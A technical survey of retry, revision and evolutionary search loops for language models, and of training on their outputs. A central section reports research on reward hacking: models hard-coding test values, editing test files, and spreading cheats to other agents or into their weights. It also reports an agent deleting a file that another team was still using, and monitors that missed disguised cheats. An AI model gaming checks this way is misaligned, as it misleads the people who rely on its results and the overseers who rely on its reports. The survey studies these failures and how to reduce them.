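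A guard that saves the last version to pass its tests can make results worse when those tests are weak. On 24 bugs from real projects, a 32-billion-parameter model without the guard completed three runs, all correct. With the guard, the system accepted nine runs, six of them wrong. All six came from two tasks where the guard's tests passed bad patches. These counts are too small to establish a general effect, but they show that once a wrong patch passes, the guard saves it as reliably as a correct one.

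### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and a small core program checks every step. Unless that core has a bug or an extra assumption has been added as an axiom, no wrong proof passes, so e is zero and the limit c/(c + e) is 100% however rarely the model succeeds. With enough tries, a weak model then produces accepted proofs as trustworthy as a strong model's, which unit tests can't guarantee.

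Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report results for both resampling and revision in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, which describes an open model that writes Lean proofs. On miniF2F, a set of 244 competition-style problems, their 32-billion-parameter model proved 88.1% with 32 independent tries per problem. When it could also revise each try twice using Lean's error messages, it proved 90.4%, or five or six more problems. A try with revisions can contain three proofs instead of one, so the two results don't use equal amounts of computation. Unlike every coding result in the earlier sections, neither figure needs to be adjusted for false passes.

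Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Someone could write a valid proof that the median function returns the middle element of every list of odd length, and the function could still be wrong for even lengths. Some mistakes are harder to spot. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim that a − b is never negative is therefore a theorem, although it is false for ordinary subtraction.

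The false-pass limit still applies if a model writes both the statement and the proof, and the loop retries both until Lean accepts. Here c is the chance of a faithful statement with a valid proof, and e is the chance of a wrong statement with a valid proof. Misstatements that make a theorem trivial are the easiest to prove, so the loop tends to select them. Having a person read the statement first, and keeping it unchanged while the model retries the proof, avoids this.

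People can usually read a theorem's formal statement even when the proof is too long to read. The statement and the definitions it relies on may take a few lines, while the proof runs to thousands. If a model writes a proof of a long-open conjecture and Lean accepts it, that rules out a faulty step, but only readers who know the conjecture can confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they had been trying to prove.

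## When does a loop against tests lead a model to cheat?

Most of the false passes described so far were accidents. A median function that omits the even case passes `median([3,1,2])` only because that test doesn't cover its mistake. But a model that can read the test could write a function that recognises this list and returns 2 without sorting it, or it could edit the test file. Researchers call it reward hacking, or cheating, when a model passes a check by exploiting how the check works instead of doing the task.

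Adding tests is better at catching accidental errors than cheating. The test `median([1,2,3,10])` catches a program that returns the mean, but a model that copies expected values from the tests can copy this test's expected value too.

It can be hard to tell from the code whether a false pass is a cheat or an honest mistake. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, counts a program as a cheat if it names specific test inputs, adjusts a value to satisfy a test against the stated rules, or modifies the test file. A general formula that happens to fit the visible tests counts as honest, so returning the mean of the list would be an honest mistake. Whether something is a cheat also depends on the instructions. In the study by Yen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function to match the tests, but it was working around a defective prompt, which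 few people would call cheating. One cheat also doesn't show that a model generally pursues whatever its grader rewards, a disposition OpenAI calls reward-seeking.

### How each loop could favour cheats

Resampling doesn't make any single attempt more likely to be a cheat, but the loop keeps a cheat that passes. The arithmetic is the same as for accidental false passes. If 40% of attempts are correct and 2% are cheats that pass, just under 5% of the loop's outputs are cheats. If a faulty test rejects every correct program, every output is a cheat, and extra tries only make the loop more likely to return one.

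Single agents in Vaid's experiments cheated 7% of the time on problems with such a test. If every attempt had that chance, ten fresh attempts would produce at least one cheat 52% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because problems differ in how readily models cheat on them.

Revision could make each later attempt more likely to cheat, because the feedback shows the model which values would pass the tests. Parameter updates make whatever passed more likely on later tasks as well.

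Researchers have measured cheating in revision loops and after training, but for resampling we have only the arithmetic above. No one seems to have run a resampling loop on tests that honest programs can't pass, or compared it with revision over the same number of attempts.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests contradict the task. They started from GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change gives one test a wrong expected value, for instance 5 where the description implies 4. A "conflicting" change adds a copy of a test with a different expected value, so that no ordinary program can pass both. For the GitHub issues, they removed any altered tests that the original fix or an unchanged program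 could pass. This and other checks left 349 issues. They instructed the model not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, so an honest model should score zero.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off GitHub tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting GitHub tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Some one-off passes may come from confusion rather than cheating, since a bug report can be vague enough for a model to mistake the wrong value for a real requirement. Confusion is a much less plausible explanation when the tests contradict each other.

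The models edited tests, wrote special cases for them, or made objects behave differently when a test compared or called them. On the conflicting GitHub tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the cheating.

The software allowed up to ten submissions and reported the failed tests after each one, which makes this a revision loop. Allowing ten submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting GitHub tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. So most of the cheating didn't depend on repeated submissions. Even the extra five points may not come from the feedback, because fresh attempts without feedback would also have given the models more chances to cheat.

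### Rates for current models

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now old. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents running 20 newer models cheat on ordinary tasks. It measures the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's models varied widely, from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Gemini 3.8 Flash figure from the same benchmark.

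Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. That pattern no longer seems to hold, since the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest models available.

The scenarios behind these figures cover much more than cheating on unit tests, so we can't read the figures as rates of that behavior. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model with a low rate on ordinary tasks could still cheat often when a faulty test leaves no honest way to pass.

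### When a cheat is already in the prompt

Vaid ran 17 experiments on problems from *ImpossibleBench*, mostly with GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents could read and run the visible tests. They were instructed not to bypass the tests and, if the task was impossible, to abandon it and explain why. In the team experiments, an agent could also open a record of its teammates' programs. This record usually labelled each program "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests.

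94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. The effect also appeared in other OpenAI models but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

Some of these experiments come close to a revision loop. In one, the agents worked alone with no earlier work to look at, and were told in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted. 44% of them cheated, compared with 6% of agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. A developer could easily put that sentence in a retry prompt, thinking it a harmless description of the stopping rule.

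Honest failures had a smaller effect. When the record showed six teammates whose correct programs had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. In a revision loop, the failures would be the model's own, which could matter. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when the cheat was presented as a teammate's.

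A retry loop would end once it accepted a cheat, so the more relevant case is a cheat that a stricter check catches. In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows the model a way to pass the visible tests. Keeping a failed program in the prompt is often worthwhile after an ordinary failure. Vaid didn't test deleting cheats from the prompt, but it is probably safer than keeping them.

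The habit of cheating also carried over within a conversation. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. Cheating also varied widely by problem. In networks of 256 agents, it reached 30% on one problem when the honest agents stayed silent, but all 3,055 agents given another problem followed the rule.

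### Training on programs that passed

Starting a new conversation doesn't help if training has already put the habit of cheating into the weights. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens, using a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model received one file with the problem and another with the test, and could rewrite both. Training rewarded it for passing the test and for correct formatting. The researchers separately checked whether the arithmetic solved the original problem, but never used that result in training.

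They first trained eight models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded attempts more likely. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the game. Training against a weak test therefore doesn't always lead to cheating, probably because a model that almost never cheats produces almost no cheats to reward.

Next, the experimenters collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed, much as a resampling loop would. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which o4-mini tended to write when it couldn't find a real solution. Before the reinforcement learning, the experimenters trained the models that hadn't learned to cheat on this collection. These models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several started to within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems at temperature zero, while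 Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated.

In another experiment with three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the collection at 2,000 solutions and replaced honest ones with cheats, so that cheats made up 5%, 10% or 20% of it. Cheating started later at 5% than at the higher shares, which is good evidence that the cheats mattered, not just the extra training. As cheating rose, the models also got worse at solving the game honestly.

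The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems, including HumanEval. Khalifa and colleagues measured it there by using a model to check programs for copied test values and hard-coded answers, because a program can also fail hidden tests because of an ordinary bug.

These were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and few real projects let a model overwrite the test that grades it. But developers of larger systems report similar problems. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent that learned during training to retrieve known fixes from a project's version history, even after the developers had removed the obvious sources. The agent did this more as it became more capable. A team that retrains a model on the successes from a retry loop should first filter them with a check that the model couldn't see or change.

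### What reduces cheating

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. A retry loop that resamples needs to know only whether the tests passed, so it loses no feedback when they are hidden. A loop that revises would lose messages such as "returned 3, expected 2.5", which can help a model find the bug but also give it a value to copy if it cheats.

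Read-only tests are a compromise. They restored performance on the original tasks and worked especially well with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but they don't stop a model from writing special cases for tests it can read. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, isolated and restored the test files and removed leftover copies of the solutions, which its models had used to earn rewards.

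Instructions are easy to change, but their effect varies. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity challenges with increasingly strict warnings against cheating. The table compares warnings with other changes to what the model reads or is allowed to do.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
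| Strict instead of loose instructions | GPT-5, conflicting GitHub issues | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop | GPT-5, conflicting GitHub issues | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop | o3, conflicting GitHub issues | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Warnings against cheating | 22 models, cybersecurity | 33.0% | 8.5% | Kouremetis |
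| Note beside an accepted cheat that the test is faulty | GPT-4.1, LiveCodeBench | 86% | 44% | Vaid |
| Note beside an accepted cheat that the test is faulty | GPT-5.6 Luna, LiveCodeBench | 95% | 81% | Vaid |

The warnings led four of the 22 models to cheat more. The option to report a faulty task reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the OpenAI models, but it barely lowered performance on the original tasks. The strict instructions had already told the models to stop if a test was wrong. With the option, the software also ended the run when a model reported a problem, instead of sending back another failure.

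A retry loop should also stop when the model reports that the task is faulty. Suppose that on an impossible task a model reports the fault 60% of the time, cheats 7% of the time and otherwise fails. A loop that treats a report as another failure and resamples returns a cheat within ten tries 52% of the time, compared with about 10% if it stops at the first report.

A second model can also look for cheats before the loop accepts a program. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the GitHub issues. One monitor missed a cheat because the agent had justified it as backward compatibility.

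Stricter tests can make matters worse if nobody checks them. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair weak suites failed on the correct solution. Adding such a test to a solvable task makes it impossible to pass without cheating. A team that has a known correct program can avoid this by running each new test on it first.

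## What if the check gives a score instead of a verdict?

Some tasks have no natural pass mark. One is to pack 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A short program can check that a packing is valid and add up the radii, but there is no set total at which the task is finished.

A developer could set a pass mark, for example by requiring a packing to beat the best known total, which was about 2.634 in early 2025. If the check returned only pass or fail, a loop would reject packings that total 1.5 and 2.6 alike and could not rank them. With scores, it can keep the 2.6 packing and try to improve it.

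### How evolutionary program search works

For problems like this, the model usually writes a program that searches for a packing, not the packing itself. The loop runs the program, scores the result, and puts good programs into later prompts with a request for a better version:

```
programs = [starting program with its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, others = choose(programs), usually favouring high scores
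    prompt = task + parent + others + their scores
    child  = sample(model, prompt)
    add child and its score to programs
return the program with the highest score
```

This evolutionary search combines selection with revision. The scores determine which programs survive, and the model writes each new program from the survivors.

A score can reduce the number of attempts needed, just as checking each step of a long job separately can. Suppose an excellent packing program needs three independent improvements, and an attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of getting each one right. A fresh attempt then has a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting all three right, but if each improvement raises the score, a loop that keeps the improvements it finds needs only about 60 attempts in all.

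That saving depends on every step raising the score. Changing the layout of the circles might lower the score until the program has also adjusted their sizes, so a loop that kept only the best program would discard the new layout. Evolutionary systems therefore often keep a variety of programs, including some with lower scores.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that paired a language model with an automatic evaluator in this way. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to about 20 lines and drew millions of samples. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples, according to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). AlphaEvolve's prompts include several earlier programs with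 their scores, and the model outputs edits to one of them.

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%, including the circle packing, where it reached 2.63586. These results don't show how much of the success came from the evolutionary search rather than from the model or the way people set up the problems.

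### Simple methods on a $20 budget

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two much simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system that has rules for choosing parent programs, rejects programs too similar to existing ones, and divides the work among several models. Each method had a model-use budget of $20 per problem on nine AlphaEvolve problems, with similar prompts that contained little specialist knowledge.

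The simplest method drew independent programs from one prompt and kept the best. The sequential method generated programs in batches of 20, and each prompt after the first included three programs from the previous batch with their scores. It chose those three at random from the programs that had run successfully, so a program's score didn't affect its chance of being chosen. After ten batches, the method started again.

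| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
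| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of longest to shortest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

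Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the sequential method did so on six. Each count includes two exact ties. AlphaEvolve's results are included for reference, since its budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

The sequential method and ShinkaEvolve perform about equally well overall, with average ranks of 1.83 and 1.89. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so another run could reverse some of the narrower results. The design of an evolutionary system can also matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets.

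The last two columns compare revision with resampling using equal compute, as an earlier section did for pass-or-fail tasks. Revision did better on four problems, resampling did better on two, and they tied on three. Revision had a clear advantage on the triangle problem, where it matched AlphaEvolve's result.

Gideoni and colleagues expected iteration to help with the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping, because a model's first program for such problems often specifies the arrangement directly instead of extending a known one. But both simple methods reached 438, so their experiment doesn't confirm that iteration helps. All three $20 searches also fell far short of 592, the record before AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve reached 593, but it probably had more specialist knowledge in its prompts as well as more money, so its result doesn't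 show whether iteration helps either.

The evidence for iteration is better in machine-learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours to write a program that makes predictions from data. The sequential method beat independent sampling in seven of ten competitions and matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for these competitions, in six. First drafts almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a debugging step to both simple methods.

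### Prompts and formulations

The prompt's contents could matter more than the search method. A packing consists of 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle. Once the centres are fixed, though, finding the best radii is a standard problem called a linear program:

```
maximise    r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆
subject to  rᵢ ≤ distance from centre i to the nearest side
            rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ distance between centres i and j
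```

Ordinary software solves this exactly, which leaves only the 52 coordinates to search. When Gideoni and colleagues added a function for this to the prompt, independent sampling reached 2.63598 with 1,000 programs, the same score as ShinkaEvolve.

Extra knowledge can also make a search's results worse. ShinkaEvolve reached a score of 2.63598 in all three runs that started from a trivial program with tiny circles in fixed positions. When it started from a more sophisticated program that arranged the circles in rings, two of three runs ended with worse packings. Adding advice about good and bad packings to the prompt fixed this.

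Changing a problem's formulation had an even larger effect. The uncertainty inequality limits how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. AlphaEvolve searched over functions built from four polynomial terms and lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482 for $20 each. None of them could have found this bound with the old formulation, because the scoring program didn't accept the functions that achieve it.

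### When a high score is luck

A noisy score creates a problem similar to false passes, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring programs also favors programs that scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design programs that call a language model repeatedly to answer questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The search scored each program on only 90 answers, three for each of 30 questions.

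The designs the searches selected lost more than 10 percentage points when tested on the following year's questions. Hand-written designs that took a majority vote lost only about 5, so harder questions can't explain the whole drop. The selected designs' scores also fell when the experimenters scored them again on the original questions, with ten answers each. One remedy that takes little compute is to score every design on a small set, then score the promising ones again on a larger set before choosing.

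Even a score without noise can also mislead if the search fits its programs to the cases that determine the score. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) rescored programming contest solutions on private test cases. Two of the four evolutionary systems overfitted the public cases on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its rating on the private cases fell by 1,610 points.

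### Hill Sampling

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, object that the simple baselines don't consistently surpass both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain. They propose another simple method, which keeps only the best program found so far:

```
best = starting program
repeat for each round:
    draw N independent edits of best from the model
    run each edit once and score it
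    if the top edit scores at least as high as best:
        best = top edit
```

N is 64 or 512. An edit that ties with the best program replaces it, which adds some variety, but the method keeps no archive and never combines programs. It uses ordinary resampling within a round and revision between rounds.

With the same number of model responses, Hill Sampling clearly beat repeated edits of the original program on circle packing. It also got the best single result on the Erdős problem, which concerns how evenly two halves of a set of whole numbers can overlap when one half is shifted. The methods did equally well on sums and differences of sets. The table gives the best results with N = 512.

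| Problem | Better | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve | Best earlier result cited | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.6359830849 | 2.6358627564 | 2.6359830774 | 14 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1.21 | 2 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380898 | 0.380923 | 0.380876 | 70 |

Setting the circle-packing record took less than five hours on eight GPUs with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model. The new record beats the earlier one by less than a hundred-millionth. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that, at that precision, whether a packing counts as valid can depend on the order in which the computer does the arithmetic.

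Hill Sampling doesn't meet the standard that Beck and colleagues set for the baselines either. On sums and differences of sets, it scored 1.1095, which only equals ShinkaEvolve's result and is below the 1.1237 that Gideoni and colleagues got from independent samples. This doesn't show that independent sampling is the better method, because Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is probably much stronger than the OLMo model that Beck and colleagues used.

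A later run by Beck and colleagues supports Gideoni and colleagues' point about formulation. The starting program for the set problem searched among whole numbers below 250, while good solutions spread their numbers over a range of hundreds of thousands or more. The later run used gpt-oss-20b with a hint about that range and without a starting program, and it reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score. The change of model may account for some of the improvement.

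Beck and colleagues also tried adding features of more elaborate systems to the search on the Erdős problem. They kept several top programs, added random or dissimilar ones, ran separate populations, and put the last program's output into the prompt. None of these changes helped significantly. Giving each program more time to run often helped, especially going from 5 to 20 seconds. Their record-setting packing program makes 128 separate starts and improves each with a standard optimiser, so much of the search happens inside a single attempt.

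### Updating the model during the search

TTT-Discover adds a parameter update to the loop. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, describe how it trains the open model gpt-oss-120b on its own attempts at a single problem. A run has 50 steps of 512 attempts and costs about $500. To choose a program s to build on, the system looks for the highest value of

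```
Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))
```

Q(s) is the best score reached by building directly on s, or the score of s itself if the system hasn't built on it yet. P(s) is larger for programs with higher scores. n(s) is the number of times the system has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of times it has built on any program, and c sets the weight of exploration. Like Thompson sampling, the rule favours promising programs but still tries ones the system has rarely built on.

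The training weights an attempt with score R in proportion to e^(βR), so a larger β concentrates the training on the best attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average score, but the goal here is to find one program that sets a record, even if most of the others score poorly.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The score was its speed, and every version of the search made 25,600 attempts. The fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

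| Search | Weights fixed | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt starts afresh | 5,352 µs | 5,274 µs |
| Attempts build on earlier programs | 2,061 µs | 1,203 µs |

Building on earlier programs cut the time by 61% without any training. Training alone cut it by about 1%, but training cut it by a further 42% once attempts could build on earlier programs. These figures come from one problem and apparently one run of each version.

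Beck and colleagues found no benefit from updating weights, even when combined with Hill Sampling. They used evolution strategies, which make small random changes to the weights and move the model towards those that score well. This raised the average score on circle packing but lowered the best score. The two studies used different training methods, models and problems, so it is unclear which difference matters. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) uses less compute by training only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a larger model with fixed weights writes the programs.

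### When to build on the survivors

The chance that a fresh sample sets a record falls predictably with each attempt. If ties are impossible, the best of n + 1 independent attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the newest is the best with probability 1/(n + 1). After 999 fresh attempts, the next has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a record, whatever the problem.

By the break-even rule for pass-or-fail tasks, an edit of the best program that takes m times as much compute as a fresh attempt is worth making after n attempts if its chance of setting a record is above roughly m/(n + 1). If m is 3, the threshold after 999 attempts is only 0.3%. This calculation ignores the size of the improvement, but it shows why editing the best program becomes more attractive as a search goes on. Fresh attempts are still better if almost no edit improves that program.

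On the Erdős problem, the best of 25,600 fresh samples from gpt-oss-120b gave a bound of 0.380906, which is better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 but not as good as TTT-Discover's 0.380876. OpenEvolve did worse than fresh samples with the same model and number of attempts, partly because its long prompts often left too little room for the model to finish its answer. A fresh program for this problem can run a numerical optimiser for up to ten minutes, so it can make a lot of progress without building on earlier programs. A fast GPU kernel needs several compatible changes to the code itself, which probably explains why building on survivors helped so much more on that task.

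Even when survivors help, the chain of edits that leads to the winning program may be short. Pelleriti and colleagues studied 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four evolutionary systems. The winning program was typically six edits away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on contest problems. Most iterations went to branches that did not lead to the winning program, and about 30% of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same chain.

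Many later edits only adjusted numerical constants, which an ordinary optimiser can do without a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues tuned the constants in 15 programs taken from partway through mathematical runs, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best result of the entire run.

A sensible plan for a new problem is to draw a batch of fresh programs, spend the same amount on edits of the best one, and compare the two sets of scores. If the edits do better, a few more rounds of editing are worthwhile, followed by ordinary tuning of the constants. If neither method makes progress, time is probably better spent on the prompt and formulation than on a more elaborate search.

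## What changes when the results are trained into the model?

TTT-Discover changed a model's weights to solve a single problem. More often, developers change the weights to make the model better at tasks it hasn't seen, which resampling and revision can't do. The simplest method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, reuses the output of a retry loop. The model attempts many training tasks, and the developer trains it further on only the attempts that the validator accepts. The developer may repeat this for several rounds.

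*SmolTulu* (2024) credits STaR, a method from 2022, with pioneering this kind of self-teaching for mathematics. It is closely related to expert iteration, which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* as a model repeatedly imitating an improved version of itself, usually the model combined with a search. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the improved version is the model plus its retry loop.

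On a single task, the attempts the developer keeps follow the distribution q from the section on resampling, which is the model's own distribution with the failures removed. Fine-tuning lowers the average of −ln π(y|x) over those attempts, and that average is lowest when π equals q. Perfect training would therefore make the model's first attempt as good as the output of the whole loop. On the median-function task, the share of correct programs would rise from 20% to 100%, and programs that average the middle values would still be three times as common as those that call the statistics module. If `median([3,1,2])` were the only test, every attempt would pass, and perfect training would leave the model's distribution unchanged.

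Real training falls short of this, partly because most of the kept attempts come from easy tasks. Suppose the model attempts each training task eight times, and each attempt has a 0.5 chance of passing on half the tasks and a 0.01 chance on the other half. About 98% of the passing attempts will be on the easy tasks, and about 92% of the hard tasks will have no passing attempts. A developer can limit the number of attempts kept per task, but that doesn't produce any passes on the hard tasks.

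The method also makes no use of failed attempts. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO, which trains on failures too. On eight reasoning benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 32.0% before training, 34.3% after fine-tuning on its correct answers, and 41.2% after GRPO. GRPO also samples new attempts as the model changes, so training on failures may not explain the whole difference.

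### How GRPO uses failures

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, often eight, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an attempt with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

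If one of eight attempts passes, the average is 0.125. Each token of the passing attempt gets 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and each token of the other seven gets 0 − 0.125 = −0.125.

| Passes among eight attempts | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The original GRPO then divides these values by the group's standard deviation. When only one sample passes, this turns 0.875 and −0.125 into about 2.65 and −0.38. Hübotter et al. and Zhang et al. skip this step to avoid biasing the training.

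If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, this happens to 92% of groups. The model therefore learns little from the hardest tasks under GRPO, as it does under rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

The verdict also doesn't show which step was wrong. Suppose a group has eight median functions, of which one passes, five omit the even case and two return the mean. The passing function and the five that omit the even case all start by sorting the list. In those five, the correct sorting line gets −0.125, the same as the faulty line after it. Comparing attempts partly corrects this. Summed over the group, the sorting line gets 0.875 − 5 × 0.125 = 0.25, while the faulty line gets −0.625.

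That correction works because the programs are short and begin identically. Two attempts with thousands of tokens of reasoning each soon share little text, so separating the good steps from the bad takes many more samples. A pointless detour in the one attempt that passed also gets 0.875.

### Does this training add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on automatically checked results. It usually makes the model's first attempts much better. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

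In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models, using up to hundreds of attempts per problem. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

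Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of solving each easy problem and a 0.02 chance of solving each hard one, with equal numbers of both. Training changes these chances to 0.6 and 0.001. Pass@1 nearly doubles, from 16% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from over 99% to 61%.

Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model solved almost no AIME problems that the base model couldn't solve. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did widen the range of problems it could solve.

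One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and on that measure training helps at every k. But Yue and colleagues had already read the reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. This small check suggests that guessing doesn't explain much of the result. The objection is also weaker for programming, where a guess rarely passes a whole suite of tests.

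In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of diversity to training that goes on too long. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about 10^−15. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems for 20 rounds, its pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between rounds 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

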